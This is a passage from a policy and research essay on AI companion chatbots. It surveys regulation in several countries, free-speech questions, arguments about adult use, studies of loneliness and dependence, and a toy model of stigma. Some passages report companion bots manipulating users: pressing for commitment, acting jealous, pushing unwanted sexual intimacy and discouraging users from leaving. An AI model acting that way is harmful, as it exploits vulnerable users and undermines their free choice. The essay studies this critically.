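China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, including adults. In its December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed regulating emotional dependence itself, which the American laws do only for minors.

Under that draft, providers had to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave. If a user threatened suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and services with a million registered users needed a security assessment. A Western liberal might welcome the two-hour reminder but still object to the state requiring companies to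 monitor every user's emotional condition.

Italy used existing privacy law to act against a companion app years before most legislatures had defined such apps. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, the authority fined the company €5 million.

The European Union's AI Act has no chapter on companions, but it prohibits AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. Breaking this ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions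 without parental consent.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, particularly on services where users share the characters they create, but it was not designed for private conversations between one person and a bot. The government's planned ban on romantic AI companions for under-18s would go further.

Australia has used industry codes that a regulator can enforce. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion services to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children, and to use age assurance if they allow such content. Fines can reach A$49.5 million.

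### The methods side by side

The table compares the main measures. The entries for China follow the December 2025 draft, and the GUARD Act remains a bill.

| Measure | Disclosure | Crisis protocol | Age limit or check | Barred features | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Everyone, at the start and every three hours | Yes | No | None | No |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone likely to be misled; known minors every three hours | Yes, with annual reports from July 2027 | No check | Sexual images and suggestions, for known minors | No |
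| California, Adam's Law | Children, repeated in long sessions | Adds a parent alert or direct helpline link | Check everyone or protect everyone as a child | Fourteen kinds of conduct; limits on memory and time | Independent, from 2029 |
| New York, S9051B | No new notice | Leaves the 2025 protocol in place | Check before offering barred features | Twelve | No |
| China, draft | Everyone, with a pause reminder after two hours | Human takeover and emergency contact | Guardian's consent for minors | Emotional manipulation; obstructing exit | Security assessment of large services |
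| GUARD Act | Everyone | No | Ban for minors | Sexual conduct and soliciting self-harm, with minors | No |

The American laws have moved from requiring notices for users to changing the product itself. A notice works only if the user responds to it, while a ban on simulated romance or a limit on memory works even if the user pays no attention. But to change a conversation, a legislature has to define what the bot may not say in words a court can apply.

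### Broad and undefined terms

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of the twelve categories in New York's description are broadly worded or undefined. She says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The law is hard to apply when the 15-year-old boy who uses a chatbot for homework asks whether his essay is any good and the bot replies that the second paragraph is strong. That reply might be honest feedback, a personal opinion or flattery, and the law bars the last two. The January draft prohibited flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. The final text dropped that condition, so it prohibits more kinds of flattery.

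Memory is a harder case. Suppose the boy writes on Monday that he has thought about hurting himself, then opens a new session on Tuesday and asks for help with algebra. A careful person would keep in mind what he wrote on Monday. New York's text prohibits the bot from using what he said about his mental health in an earlier session, with no exception for safety. California's definition of memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

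The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation, which New York doesn't define. If each flattering message is a separate violation, a thousand of them could cost a company $25 million. A company facing that risk would probably make its bot curt with every teenager or refuse to serve teenagers at all. ITIF predicted this over-restriction.

Defenders of the law have reasonable replies. The attorney general can issue rules that clarify the terms, and no private lawyer can bring a case over a single compliment. Broad wording also closes loopholes. If a statute prohibited only the words "please don't go", a company could train its bot to say instead that it had just remembered something exciting. Norms are no more precise than the law, since nobody knows exactly what a taboo on clingy chatbots would forbid.

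The first reply would be stronger if companies had more time, since the law takes effect about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. California's wording suggests that legislators can be more exact and keep the same aim. Its Adam's Law targets praise that is "disproportionate to the context" and requires reasonable measures, so one stray compliment wouldn't automatically break it. Gluck's objection is serious for the New York categories on opinions, flattery and memory, but much weaker against the bans on sexual material and on encouraging suicide, because a company has little excuse for not knowing what those bans mean.

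### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws against speech, and a chatbot produces only words, sounds and images. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that the games were protected speech and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. A company could argue that the same protection covers a bot's opinions, or a fictional character who claims to be alive.

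The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. The Business Council raised constitutional concerns about New York's bill. The law firm Nelson Mullins describes an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and interstate commerce grounds. An executive order can't strike down a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

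One reply is that these laws regulate product design, and that no speaker is expressing an idea when a model generates a plea for the user to stay. In May 2025, the federal trial judge hearing the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death declined, in a preliminary ruling, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. But this reply doesn't address the users, who may have a right to receive the words even if the machine has no right to produce them.

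A more cautious defence considers each method separately. American courts have long allowed states to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, so a required notice that the bot is a machine is fairly likely to survive a legal challenge. States may also restrict minors' access to sexual material, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Limits on session length and push notifications don't depend on what the bot says. Courts are most likely to strike down provisions that regulate the content of ordinary conversation, above all New York's bar on personal opinions.

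Both New York laws and both California laws contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. For example, a court could strike down New York's rule on opinions and leave the ban on encouraging secrecy or self-harm in place.

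## The case for accepting adult use

Some writers think adults with AI companions should face neither shame nor special restrictions, meaning rules that limit them because of the kind of relationship they have. On this view, how the 58-year-old woman with the ChatGPT persona spends her evenings is her business alone, not her sister's or the New York attorney general's.

Most of the case comes from two essays. In *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn’t judge*, the philosopher Neil McArthur (2025) asks the public to accept romantic relationships with AI and predicts that they will mostly turn out fine. In *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, Kaj Sotala (2023) says more about how these relationships might help. Sotala disclosed that he worked for a company developing coaching chatbots, though he did not expect anyone to fall in love with them.

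### Users' reasons

Many users never set out to find a companion. Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, first used AI for tasks like calculating the calories in her dogs' food, as she told Amelia Tait for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (2026). By the end of 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a persona of the chatbot Claude. None of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* had planned a romance either.

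Six of those 13 said AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not, and five valued not being judged. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent (autistic or with ADHD), and about half described past trauma. At least five had human partners. The researchers found them through companion forums and TikTok, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had quit and regretted using AI companions.

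*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum, quotes a poster who compared choosing a chatbot over human partners to choosing filet mignon over "a wrinkled gas station hotdog".

### Choice in intimate life

McArthur appeals to a principle he thinks most people already hold, that others should respect a person's intimate choices when those choices harm nobody else. AI companionship seems to meet that condition easily, because the relationship involves no second person who could be hurt.

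Sometimes an adult's use also affects a partner, though. In *Large Language Lovers*, one participant's husband asked her to give up her AI companion. She told him that she loved it in a different way and that this took nothing away from him. Another participant's wife didn't mind. The husband may have a real grievance, but liberal states mostly leave couples to settle such grievances themselves.

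The principle also proves less than McArthur wants. Isaac Shur and Aaron Rabinowitz, who think many of these relationships are bad for the user's character, could accept it. A right to choose protects the woman from coercion, but her sister can still disapprove. To argue that others shouldn't judge her, McArthur needs to show that the relationships are mostly harmless or good. He suggests that they are "beneficial and healthy" but concedes that there is little data on the long-term effects, so his case against judging depends on a prediction.

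Even if the forecast is wrong, there may be reason to hold back blame, because blame can isolate people further. A young adult interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the worst part of having an AI partner was "that you can't tell anyone".

A more serious objection is that users may not be choosing freely, since a decision to stay means less when the product works to prevent them from leaving. MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* asks whether anyone can meaningfully consent to a system that is both superior and submissive. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, the bots pushed for commitment, acted jealous and insisted on sexual intimacy that users did not always want.

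Users don't generally describe themselves as trapped. When the *Large Language Lovers* researchers asked 43 people with companions what influenced their relationships, they put themselves first and their social circles last, behind the AI company. But people under skilled pressure often feel in control, so this is weak evidence that users are. Some forum members notice the pressure. One poster in *My Boyfriend is AI* reported a push towards sexual interactions "that wasn't there before" and wondered whether advertisements would come next.

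The objection seriously weakens the autonomy argument for companions that pressure users to stay, but it supports removing that pressure rather than restricting adult use. Gambling regulators similarly inspect the machines and leave adult gamblers alone. If a companion let its user leave without protest, her choice to use it would regain most of its weight.

### Compared with what?

The psychologist Paul Bloom asks readers to picture an 80-year-old with dementia whom no relative visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, no matter how often she repeated herself. "What could be better?" he says in Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025). Some people become delusional or suicidal after talking to a chatbot, but he asks whether that happens more often than after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend.

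Applying the comparison to romance, Sotala grants that a good human relationship is better than a chatbot. But a chatbot may be better than an abusive partner or no partner, and having that alternative may make it easier to demand better treatment. He also doubts that loneliness reliably drives people to look for partners. Someone can be so lonely that dating seems hopeless, and desperation puts other people off. He compares emotional needs to hunger, which people can stop thinking about once they have eaten. He quotes one user, Scott, who said his AI companion's support made him want to treat his wife the same way.

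Bloom's example of a woman kept at home by illness is about as favourable to AI companions as an example can be, because without one she may have nobody to talk to. Chronic loneliness affected 7.1% of British adults in 2023, according to official figures cited by the Bennett School (2025), but people aged 16 to 29 were nearly four times as likely to report it as people over 70. A lonely 22-year-old without a companion might get tired of being alone and make friends within the next year.

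McArthur cites a preliminary study in which loneliness played no measurable role in people's desire for a relationship with an AI, but a wish to explore romantic fantasies safely did. This supports the autonomy argument, because someone pursuing a fantasy is choosing more freely than someone in despair. But it weakens the argument that compares AI companionship with having no company, which would then apply to fewer users than Bloom and Sotala suppose.

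The hunger analogy could also support the opposite conclusion. A companion may work like a meal that gives a person the energy to go out, or like sweets that spoil the appetite for dinner. Sotala expects users to notice which needs a chatbot leaves unmet and to look elsewhere for those. That was more plausible in early 2023, when he was writing and chatbots were much cruder. As companions improve, they leave fewer needs unmet, so users have less reason to return to other people. In his own examples, one user deleted the chatbot because something felt off, but another felt addicted to an AI that "will never say goodbye". Sotala suspects that this is closer to infatuation than to lasting addiction, but his evidence is only anecdotal.

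Critics also say that the support is fake. The Harvard Gazette describes Sherry Turkle's new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, as a response to a "fundamental lie we're telling ourselves". Sotala replies that a good listener mostly helps people put their own thoughts in order, and that journals do this without understanding anything. The reply is partly fair, but unlike a journal, an AI companion can flatter its user. Bloom also worries about flattery, especially of young people. In his New Yorker essay, which Pereira (2025) summarises in *A.I. is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem*, he warned that relieving loneliness might undermine part of what makes people human.

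So Bloom and Sotala ask the right question, but the answer differs between users. Earp and colleagues make a more defensible version of the claim. They argue that, with safeguards, companions may help people whom anxiety, trauma or distance cuts off from other sources of support.

### Earlier alarms

Unusual relationships have alarmed people before. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel (2023), in *The robots are here*, recall that less than a decade earlier, many couples who had met online would lie about how they met. Almost nobody does that now. McArthur and Markie Twist, in The Conversation's *For the love of technology*, had already proposed "digisexuality" as a new sexual identity. They predicted that a growing number of people would rely entirely on artificial agents for sex and partnership. This seems to conflict with McArthur's later assurance that AI lovers won't replace human ones, though both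 could be true if the number of such people stays small.

These precedents show that disgust is poor evidence of harm, but not that AI companions are harmless. A dating site is no longer involved once two people have met, while the company behind an AI companion stays in the relationship for as long as it lasts. People also remember false alarms better than warnings that proved right, such as those about cigarettes.

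Some fears turn out to be partly justified. In 1775 the authorities in Leipzig banned Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, fearing that readers would imitate the hero's suicide. Although the ban looks absurd today, later research found that prominent news coverage of suicides can lead to more of them, and many news organisations now follow guidelines for reporting them. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy paper whose title alludes to the novel, compares chatbots with novels and video games. It argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm because, unlike Goethe, they keep some control after release and can monitor what users do.

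### Who has to prove what

Liberals usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict something, but Roman Leventov, who called for regulating AI partners in 2023, puts it on the companies that make them. He is about 75% confident that unregulated AI partners will do damage on the scale of social media's, chiefly by drawing young men away from human relationships and so lowering the birth rate. He would not let companies try the technology on millions of people until long-term psychological experiments had shown that it helps young users. For now, he would admit new users only if they were over 30, had a clinical condition that could endanger a human partner, or had a psychotherapist's recommendation.

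This is roughly how governments treat a new medicine, a comparison Bernstein (2026) makes in *From bans to recalls*. Drug companies must show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. Under her proposal, the maker of an AI companion would have to show that it stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Her most urgent concern is children, but she thinks adults can lose social skills too.

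The best reason for reversing the burden of proof is that wrongly delaying companions would do less harm than wrongly allowing them. A delay would deprive lonely people of some years of comfort, but if companions turn out to be bad after a government has allowed them, millions of people will already be attached to them. Leventov points out that nobody can simply switch off a platform full of people in love. People have largely formed these attachments already, which is why Bernstein treats recalls as more urgent than approval.

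But unlike a pill, an AI companion changes with every update and with what its user tells it, so a trial of one version may reveal little about the version in use a few months later.

Average effects can also hide differences between users. Suppose a year-long trial found that a companion helped 20 people in every hundred, harmed 20 and made no difference to the rest. A drug regulator would probably reject it, but hardly anyone would ban novels or marriage on the same result. People would instead try to find out who was harmed. Such a split is quite possible. *The AI Amplifier Effect*, based on 30 interviews, found that companions intensify the user's existing emotional state, with good, neutral and bad outcomes.

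Leventov's entry rule would also miss people like Vera. She signed up for a general assistant, and no check when she signed up would have predicted the persona she named Theodore. To catch younger people like her, a government would have to keep everyone under 30 away from general assistants or monitor their conversations for signs of love.

Leventov also worries that AI relationships will lower the birth rate, a collective harm that the libertarian reply "what business is it of yours?" ignores. IAI's *AI, intimacy, and the end of love* calls that reply a trap because it considers these relationships one individual at a time. But if a state may keep a 28-year-old from a chatbot so that he will have children, it could restrict contraception on the same grounds. Most liberals would oppose that, even if the forecast about births were correct.

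A company that profits from an AI companion and holds the records can reasonably be required to show that the product is safe, but an adult who uses it shouldn't have to show that her relationship with it is good for her.

### Strict duties for companies and limits for children

Accepting adult use is therefore compatible with a good deal of regulation. McArthur wants governments to hold companies accountable when their chatbots encourage harmful behaviour, to require better privacy protection, and to consider restricting younger users' access or controlling how bots behave with them. He also wants schools to teach about companions without stigmatising pupils who use them. His principle protects people who can make intimate choices for themselves, and a 15-year-old has a much weaker claim to that protection.

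Some critics of the industry reach a similar conclusion. Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions* argues that panic about users has distracted from the companies that encourage dependence. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are not therapists* identifies "design and deployment responsibility" as the core issue, not user behaviour.

Accepting adult use is thus compatible with crisis protocols, liability and most of California's rules for children, but not with taboos aimed at users or Leventov's minimum age of 30. It is also an argument against some company policies. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified users, then abandoned its "adult mode" in March 2026. *Large Language Lovers* reports that worries about attachment and company power were part of the reason.

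Age checks exist to protect children, but adults have to go through them too. Someone who accepts adult use of AI companions can tolerate this if the check is quick and private, as it is when buying alcohol.

Rules against manipulation can also take away something an adult wants. Vera's companion, Theodore, gave Tait a self-description that begins "possessive, protective, devoted". Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt that possessive bots violated their boundaries. A law against possessive companions would help those participants but might spoil Theodore for Vera. The natural solution is to forbid such behaviour by default and let adults opt in, though a company could easily make opting in just one more box to tick.

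### The facts in dispute

People who rely on norms, people who want laws and people who accept adult use disagree partly about values. But much of their disagreement would change if they knew more about five things.

- **How much harm do companions do, and to whom?** If serious harm is rare among adults and concentrated among minors, the case for leaving adults alone is strong. If it is common among adults who chose freely, McArthur's forecast fails.
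- **What does stigma do?** Disapproval might lead people to stop, or it might only teach them to hide their use, in which case the case for norms loses its main tool against users.
- **Do voluntary limits hold?** Professional codes and company policies could make many laws unnecessary, but only if companies keep to them when that costs money.
- **Do disclosure rules and age limits work?** If users ignore the notices and teenagers get round the checks, these laws cost adults privacy for very little.
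- **What does withdrawal cost?** If losing a companion does serious harm, bans and sudden redesigns can hurt the people they are meant to protect. It would also make Leventov's warning about acting too late more persuasive.

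## Who is harmed by AI companions and who benefits

People who use chatbots for company tend to report lower well-being than people who use them for other things. This pattern would appear even if companions had no effect on anyone, because lonely people have more reason to want a companion. Critics still often read it as evidence of harm.

Users of AI companions can be lonelier than non-users even if the companions have no effect on how anyone feels. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a village are lonely, and 100 of them get a companion, as do 100 of the other 800. Half of all users are then lonely, compared with one in eight non-users. Users would still look worse off if the companions had helped a little.

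An illness like the 58-year-old woman's can create the same illusion, because it can make someone lonely and also leave her at home with time to talk to a chatbot. To find out how companions affect people, researchers have to follow users over time or, better, randomly assign who gets a companion.

### The Stanford survey

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of companion users, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Its well-being score combined answers about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

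Only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51% described their bots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The 12% had lower well-being than others who used the bots equally intensively, with a regression coefficient of −0.48. The coefficient was −0.22 in a second model, which controlled for the number of close friends and relatives but not for intensity of use, so part of the gap may reflect how few people these users had around them.

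More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but not among people who mainly wanted company. In that group, people who confided more in their chatbots had lower well-being. Among chats with a lot of personal disclosure, 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Confiding in a chatbot may do harm, or, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, low well-being may come first, since people in distress may have more to confide.

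### Following people over time

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to establish whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants were using chatbots socially at any one time.

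Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more in one survey tended to feel more isolated in the next. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use may reinforce each other, but isolation was measured with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not predict less connection later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

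*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from the Stanford group, began with 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How heavily people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being at the follow-up. But people who were still heavily engaged at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

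That result is weaker than it sounds. The indirect effect of early use on later well-being was only about −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale, too small to notice in daily life. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so they can't tell whether the chatbots crowded out friends or people who had lost touch with their friends kept using their chatbots. Also, 63% of the original sample had dropped out, largely because they had left the recruitment site.

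*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) instead matched Replika users on Reddit with similar people and compared how the two groups' posts changed. The Replika users came to write more about other people and about grief, and their posts showed more signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking. Matching accounts for differences that existed beforehand, but not for new events. A breakup, for example, could lead someone both to start using Replika and to write darker posts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says that the users researchers interviewed often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup.

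### What randomised trials find

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who talks to a chatbot, so how lonely people are doesn't affect who is chosen. Companions relieved loneliness in the short term in the trials so far, but had little lasting effect on it.

The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). A review of the research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that in their experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. The review describes the relief as temporary.

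A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether the relief accumulates over two weeks. It assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%.

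The comparison was a little unfair to the chatbot, because the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand. It is also unclear whether the bot remembered earlier chats. Even so, the two sets of results are compatible, because a conversation can ease someone's loneliness that night without reducing it two weeks later.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial that small could miss a modest effect. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the measure didn't distinguish good impacts from bad ones, so this isn't evidence of harm.

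OpenAI and MIT ran a larger trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, by text or voice, and sent over 300,000 messages. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This finding is a correlation, with the same problem as the survey data, though people often cite it as experimental proof of harm. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

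The largest trials come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the inner workings of a language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the least were formal and distant. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

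The warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation, though less as the weeks went by. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way) or social health. But they made people more attached. Sadness when conversations ended was six points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions, and people wanted future AI companionship more.

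These trials share a weakness. They give ordinary adults a chatbot for a few minutes a day, whereas the most worrying users choose their own companion and talk to it for hours. The artificial setting may matter less than it seems. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 companion users a generic bot once a week, and by the third week the users were coming to see it much as they saw their own companions. But no trial has randomly assigned people to months of heavy use, and doing so ethically would be hard.

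### Do the loneliest users gain or lose?

Two widely discussed findings seem to contradict each other. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that intense chatbot use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of Japanese adults by Nakagomi and colleagues, in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest.

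The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Sample.** Everyone in the Stanford survey already used Character.AI, so it compares people who want company with people who want entertainment or help. The Japanese survey covered adults more widely and asked how companion use itself related to well-being.
- **Product.** Character.AI is built around role-play. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, and dark or risky role-play in 31%. Someone who chats with a general assistant about her day is doing something quite different.
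- **Measure.** The Stanford team counted close friends and relatives, while the Japanese result concerns how lonely people felt. A person can have two friends and be content, or have twenty and be lonely.

The conflict is also smaller in the Stanford paper itself than in the press summary. People with few close ties were more likely to seek company from chatbots, and they had lower well-being. But Zhang and colleagues found no sign that using chatbots for company increased or reduced the disadvantage of having few ties. Their coefficients suggest that heavy use was more strongly associated with higher well-being among people with few ties than among people with many. The paper therefore gives little support to the claim that companions are especially bad for isolated people, but it also gives no evidence that companions make up for missing friends.

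A survey of older people in Guangzhou suggests a way to reconcile the findings. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. Among the users, however, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so loneliness may have led to dependence rather than the reverse. The results still fit the idea that a chatbot's company can help an isolated person as long as she doesn't rely on it too heavily.

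Other surveys also suggest that how people use companions matters more than how much. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) studied 404 regular users and found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness, but usage did not directly predict it. Among 666 Chinese users, Liu, Shih and colleagues found almost no direct link between loneliness and emotional dependence after accounting for how humanlike people found their companion and how well it met their needs.

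So we have no good reason to assume that the 58-year-old woman's evening conversations are making her lonelier. A phone call from a person would probably help her more, but she may not have anyone who would call.

### How common is dependence?

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more and like it less over the month, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the researchers sorted people by whether two sets of ratings rose or fell, and some people will end up in each group by chance.

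Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of wanting something they enjoyed less and less. When warm versions were combined with emotional conversations, which is closest to real companionship, it was one more for every 11. If that holds outside the trial, a product with a million users could lead tens of thousands of people into this pattern.

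In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 real conversations that 110 adults had had with Replika or Character.AI. They drew up a taxonomy of relational risks that separates 14 signs of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or deferring to the bot's judgement, from actual harm. At least one sign appeared in 63% of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%, or about 12.

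Both figures are rough, because the users had volunteered their chats and the team left out transcripts that were entirely role-play. Transcripts also miss harm the user never mentions, such as lost sleep or a neglected friend. But the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to treat every sign of attachment as harm.

### Teenagers

Almost none of this evidence is about minors. The surveys and trials above studied adults or, at UBC, first-semester students. A 15-year-old may react differently because he is still learning how to disagree with people, make up with them and tolerate being bored by them, and an AI companion requires none of these skills.

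*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is the largest recent study of teenagers' accounts of using AI companions. The researchers started with nearly 900,000 Reddit posts and extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17. The posters said the bots comforted them, let them explore who they were and helped them practice difficult conversations. They also described being unable to stop, replacing friends with bots and falling behind at school. Some felt guilty towards a bot or grieved for it even though they knew it was artificial.

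The study shows what overreliance is like for teenagers but not how common it is, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and attempts to quit, and then told a language model to favour quotations about dependence. Teenagers who use chatbots casually also rarely post about it on Reddit. The ages are guesses too, since the model that picked out teenagers' posts relied on clues such as mentions of parents and exams. When the researchers checked it on 1,000 posts, it missed about a quarter of those they had labelled as teenagers'.

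A parent could reasonably conclude from this that some teenagers become seriously dependent and that it is worth watching for. We don't know whether this happens to one in five teenagers or one in five hundred.

### Targeted or general restraint

If AI companions harm a minority of users, restraints should target only that minority. General limits make more sense if companions harm most users a little.

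For adults, the evidence favours targeting restraints at people who are dependent or whose use is out of control. Signs of trouble cluster in this group, while average effects over weeks or months are close to zero. This counts against both a taboo on all companion use and Leventov's proposed minimum age of 30. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated steps that respond to recurring patterns in a user's conversations. Acting on the first sign would be clumsy, because in their sample it would have interrupted about five conversations without visible harm for each conversation with visible harm.

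Targeting that minority is intrusive, however, because usually only the company can find them, and it would have to analyse people's most private conversations for signs of dependence.

The Oxford trial suggests that a general rule making bots less relationship-seeking can protect a vulnerable minority without restricting anyone's access. Such a rule would reduce the risk for every user, so nobody would have to work out in advance who is vulnerable. The trial found no lasting benefit from the more relationship-seeking versions, so most users would lose little except some pleasure.

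Two kinds of harm that these studies can't rule out could still justify broader measures. One is rare catastrophe. If companions led to one death a year for every 10,000 users, a month-long trial with 2,000 people would almost certainly not record any. The case for crisis protocols therefore can't depend on such trials, and it doesn't need to, because the protocols burden ordinary users very little.

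AI companions may also harm people who don't use them. Zhang and colleagues point out in their follow-up that when someone spends his evenings with a chatbot, his friends lose his company. If this happened on a large scale, even people who had never used a companion app would be lonelier. Comparing users with non-users would miss this effect, and nobody has measured it yet.

There is too little evidence to say whether harm to minors is concentrated or widespread. No trials show whether general limits on what companions may do with children are needed, so those limits have to rest on caution and on children's inability to consent.

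## Whether stigma reduces harmful use or hides it

Stigma is disapproval that marks a person as lesser for what they do or are. Users can face it from other people or direct it at themselves. People who want to restrain AI companions through norms count on stigma to make users stop, but users who fear judgement may instead continue in secret.

### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a user gains 10 points from an AI companion but would lose 40 from other people's judgement if they found out. She does better to give the companion up if the chance of discovery is above 25%. At 50%, for example, her expected loss is 20 points, which outweighs the benefit, but at 10% it is only 4, so she keeps the companion.

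But she can hide the companion by deleting chats and telling small lies. Suppose hiding it takes away 3 points in bother and cuts the chance of discovery from 50% to 10%. Her total loss is now 7 points, so she still comes out ahead. The disapproval has made her secretive, when it would have made her quit if she couldn't hide her use. Disapproval twice as harsh would raise her total loss to 11 points and make her stop, but someone who gets 30 points from a companion would still keep it.

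The people who get 30 points presumably have little other company, like the 58-year-old woman with the ChatGPT persona, and they also have fewer people around to catch them. So stigma should work better on casual users with busy social lives than on isolated people who rely on their companions.

Hiding companion use also makes it harder for friends to notice problems, which the user may not take into account. A friend who sees enough of the habit to mock it can also see when the user stops sleeping or going out. Suppose 100 people use companions openly, 20 of them become dependent, and friends notice half of those cases, leaving ten people to struggle unnoticed. If stigma then drives away half of all users, dependent or not, and the rest hide their use so well that friends notice only one case in ten, ten dependent users remain and nine of them go unnoticed. Stigma has halved the number of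 dependent users but hardly changed the number who struggle alone. If dependence makes quitting harder and only five of the 20 dependent users quit, 13 or 14 go unnoticed, which is more than before.

All these numbers are invented, and noticing a problem matters only if the friend then helps. The model shows that even an accurate count of users would not settle whether stigma had done any good.

### What users say

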